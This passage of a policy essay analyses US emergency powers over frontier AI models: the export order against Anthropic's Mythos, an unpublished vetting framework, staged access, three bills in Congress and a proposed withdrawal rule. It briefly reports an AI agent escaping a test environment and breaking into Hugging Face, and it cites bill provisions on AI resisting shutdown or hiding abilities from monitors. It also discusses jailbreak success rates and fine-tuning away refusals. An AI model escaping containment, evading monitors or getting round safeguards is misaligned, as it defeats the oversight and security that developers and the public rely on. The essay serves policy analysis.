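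The order's legal basis was doubtful. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had published three opinions saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

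The episode was a test of emergency powers, with mixed results. The government withdrew a closed model within hours, far faster than operators could have built any protection. But one narrow bypass led to an order that affected every user, nobody had published a standard of evidence for such an order, and organisations that were using Mythos to protect infrastructure lost access to it for two weeks.

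### A limited preview and an unpublished framework

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed and launched a preview on 26 June for around 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The company did not name them. In its announcement, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. The administration cleared a broad launch in the second week of July.

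A delay of about two weeks costs most customers little. But 20 organisations can represent only a tiny part of American infrastructure.

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but didn't publish it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Officials showed it to large AI companies on 4 August. People briefed on those meetings told reporters that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. The government would store the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. Those precautions are important because thieves could try to steal the government's copy as well as the company's.

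Officials also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, not early versions, according to Fortune (2026). Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results but leaves less time to act on them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define a capability level that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models will pass it, so that the authorities have more time to prepare.

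In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share models with foreign governments.

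### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and Dean Ball, formerly of the Trump White House, agree that the voluntary system is licensing in practice. In June, Ball wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved, and that the administration didn't seem to know either.

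Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the June controls implicitly threaten every developer. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Conner also worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access, or hold back a model to help a competitor.

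The administration calls the framework voluntary and, in its order, presents this as a way to deal with new security risks without burdensome regulation. The framework is legally voluntary, since a developer that declines to take part doesn't violate the order. But a company that had watched the June controls would be taking a considerable risk if it refused, so Ball and Conner describe the system more accurately than the administration does.

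They object mainly to the lack of rules. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override an order.

Unclear rules also affect customers. Five Democratic senators pressed the administration in August about its opaque standards, and Fortune (2026) quotes their warning that sudden restrictions could create "an opening for the PRC". A utility abroad that could lose an American model overnight has a reason to choose a Chinese open-weight model it can run itself. One analyst told Fortune that price mattered more, but agreed that unpredictability made the problem worse.

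Officials could make the process much more predictable without revealing the secret tests. Tech Policy Press suggests publishing the kinds of capability that make a model covered and the standard of evidence required, so that a developer can tell before training ends whether to expect a review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners, since a utility can't currently find out whether it qualifies.

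### Staged access and the defenders it leaves out

AI companies practise staged access mainly by selling different versions of the same model. Anthropic reserves Mythos for approved partners and offers Fable, which has stronger safeguards, to everyone else. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Unlike a delayed release, these restrictions can stay in place for as long as the danger lasts.

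This approach works only if the safeguards on the public version hold. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI). If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers and watches risky accounts more closely. Anthropic also relies on several layers of safeguards, and says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such tricks.

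Strong safeguards also block honest users. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this makes it harder to trick them into allowing dangerous ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Security staff would be affected most, because an engineer who asks whether a pump controller has a known flaw sounds much like a hacker.

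Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that Astra's safeguards may also interrupt work unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT can review the flagged action, but if another company's software is running the task through OpenAI's API, the task stops. A utility shouldn't let an essential process depend on such a task.

Approving more defenders reduces this problem but makes leaks more likely. If each partner had a 0.1% chance per month of letting an intruder use its account, the chance of at least one leak in a given month would be 2% with 20 partners and 86% with 2,000. The developer could close a stolen account, so a leak of this kind is much less serious than stolen weights. Even so, a company that makes controllers for thousands of plants should get access before a town with one part-time technician. The town would benefit more from the company's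 fixes, or from a shared security team that has access, than from its own access.

### Three bills in Congress

Two of the bills would create emergency powers, and the third would ban some AI systems outright.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred | A model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A system is superintelligent or has listed "precursor" traits |
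| Authority | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Secretary of Commerce | The ban itself; the bill also creates a Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Effect | Limits on access, up to a full shutdown | Suspension or restriction | A ban on these systems and a pause in advanced AI development |
| Status | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and sent to two committees | Introduced in September 2026; not law |

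Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes the bill as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is narrower, because the Secretary can order a shutdown only after finding that an incident has occurred. The listed incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. They also include a system resisting a shutdown or hiding its abilities from a monitor, so in some cases the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt.

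The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion might cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent, which happened during a cybersecurity exercise. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agent had escaped from one, so lawyers could argue either side. The bill also fits attacks by hackers poorly, because its definitions concern AI that acts against its developer's or operator's intentions, and a model that a hacker uses to cut off a town's water is doing what the hacker intended.

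Orders under the bill have no end date. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue. Asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill initially applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so few could afford to ignore an order.

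The bill has a useful provision for utilities. Officials writing the rules on shutdowns must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and they can require developers to be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act is more pre-emptive. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risks, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* gives the threshold as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, the same figures as in California's SB 53. A test showing that a model could black out a region might therefore justify an order before any attack. The bill also provides for licensed independent verifiers, so the developer and the government wouldn't be the only sources of evidence.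 The House sent the bill to the committees for energy and commerce and for science (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the bill would apply to AI that already exists. By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

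A halt would address the danger of superintelligence but do much less about present dangers. GPT-6 Astra can already find and exploit unknown flaws, and open-weight developers outside the United States could still catch up with it during an American pause.

### Open-weight and foreign models

The unpublished framework doesn't restrict open models after their release. POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes officials as trying to limit security risks without losing the technology race to Beijing. Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*).

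Even then, a framework that depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill would have little influence on Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists other measures the administration has considered, such as blacklisting Chinese companies, advising against their models, or making American firms that host those models liable for breaches. These could keep Chinese models out of American businesses, including utilities, but they wouldn't stop a hacker from downloading the weights.

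A developer can make an open-weight model less dangerous before publishing it. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%.

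Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 81% of the time would succeed at least once in two tries about 96% of the time. The new model is also far more capable than the one it replaced. Filtering is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because people who download the weights can often remove refusals with a little extra training but would have to teach missing knowledge from scratch. Moonshot also showed that a Chinese company will give up some capability for safety without an American rule.

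Chinese regulators might require more of this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that China's national emergency plan now lists AI incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory already includes warning levels for hacking ability, and a model that crosses the highest one can have its release limited. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make tests for catastrophic risks mandatory. The United States can't impose such tests on China, but it could share test methods, since Chinese utilities are also vulnerable to hackers who use open-weight models.

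### A worked rule for emergency withdrawal

Withdrawing a model is worth the cost only when the danger is close. Suppose withdrawing a popular model costs its users $5 million a day and would halve the risk of an attack that does $2 billion in damage. By the earlier formula, the withdrawal breaks even when the probability of an attack is 0.5% per day, or about 14% over a month. Few warnings would justify a month's withdrawal on those figures, so the power to order one should expire quickly.

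The rule below is an illustration, and Congress would have to create the authority for it.

- **Trigger:** In a replica of a utility, a model that the public can use gets from the office network to the pump controls in at least two of ten attempts, without expert help. A newly discovered way around the model's safeguards counts if it makes this possible.
- **Evidence:** A federally funded research centre runs the test and a second team repeats it. Both teams also test the best freely available models. If those do as well, a withdrawal would gain little, so the government can't order one.
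- **Who decides:** The Secretary of Homeland Security decides, on CISA's advice. NIST sets the pass mark in advance, so the official who issues the order can't change the standard.
- **Time limit:** The first team's result is enough for 72 hours. Confirmation by the second team extends the order by 14 days, and new evidence can extend it once more by 30 days. After that, only Congress can prolong it.
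- **Appeal:** The developer sees the evidence within 24 hours and can go to court immediately. The order stays in force, but it lapses if the court hasn't ruled within seven days. The government publishes a summary within the same week.
- **Exception for defenders:** Equipment makers, shared security teams and operators on a list drawn up beforehand keep their access. A utility that uses the model in its operations can switch to an earlier version.

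Under this rule, Amazon's bypass would probably not have led to an order, because finding some software flaws falls far short of taking over a plant. Even if the first team had judged it more serious, the second would have found out within days whether older models could do the same. Fable would then have been unavailable for at most three days instead of 19, and the defenders who used Mythos would have kept access to it throughout.

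In a more serious case, a bypass might let the public version of a model take over the replica's pumps in six of ten attempts, while no freely available model succeeded in any. The government could stop public access the same day, and the developer would have 17 days to repair the safeguards before the government needed new evidence.

An order cannot recall an open-weight model once it has been released. If such a model then passed the test, CISA could send the result to utilities, which could use it to trigger the first stages of their isolation plans.
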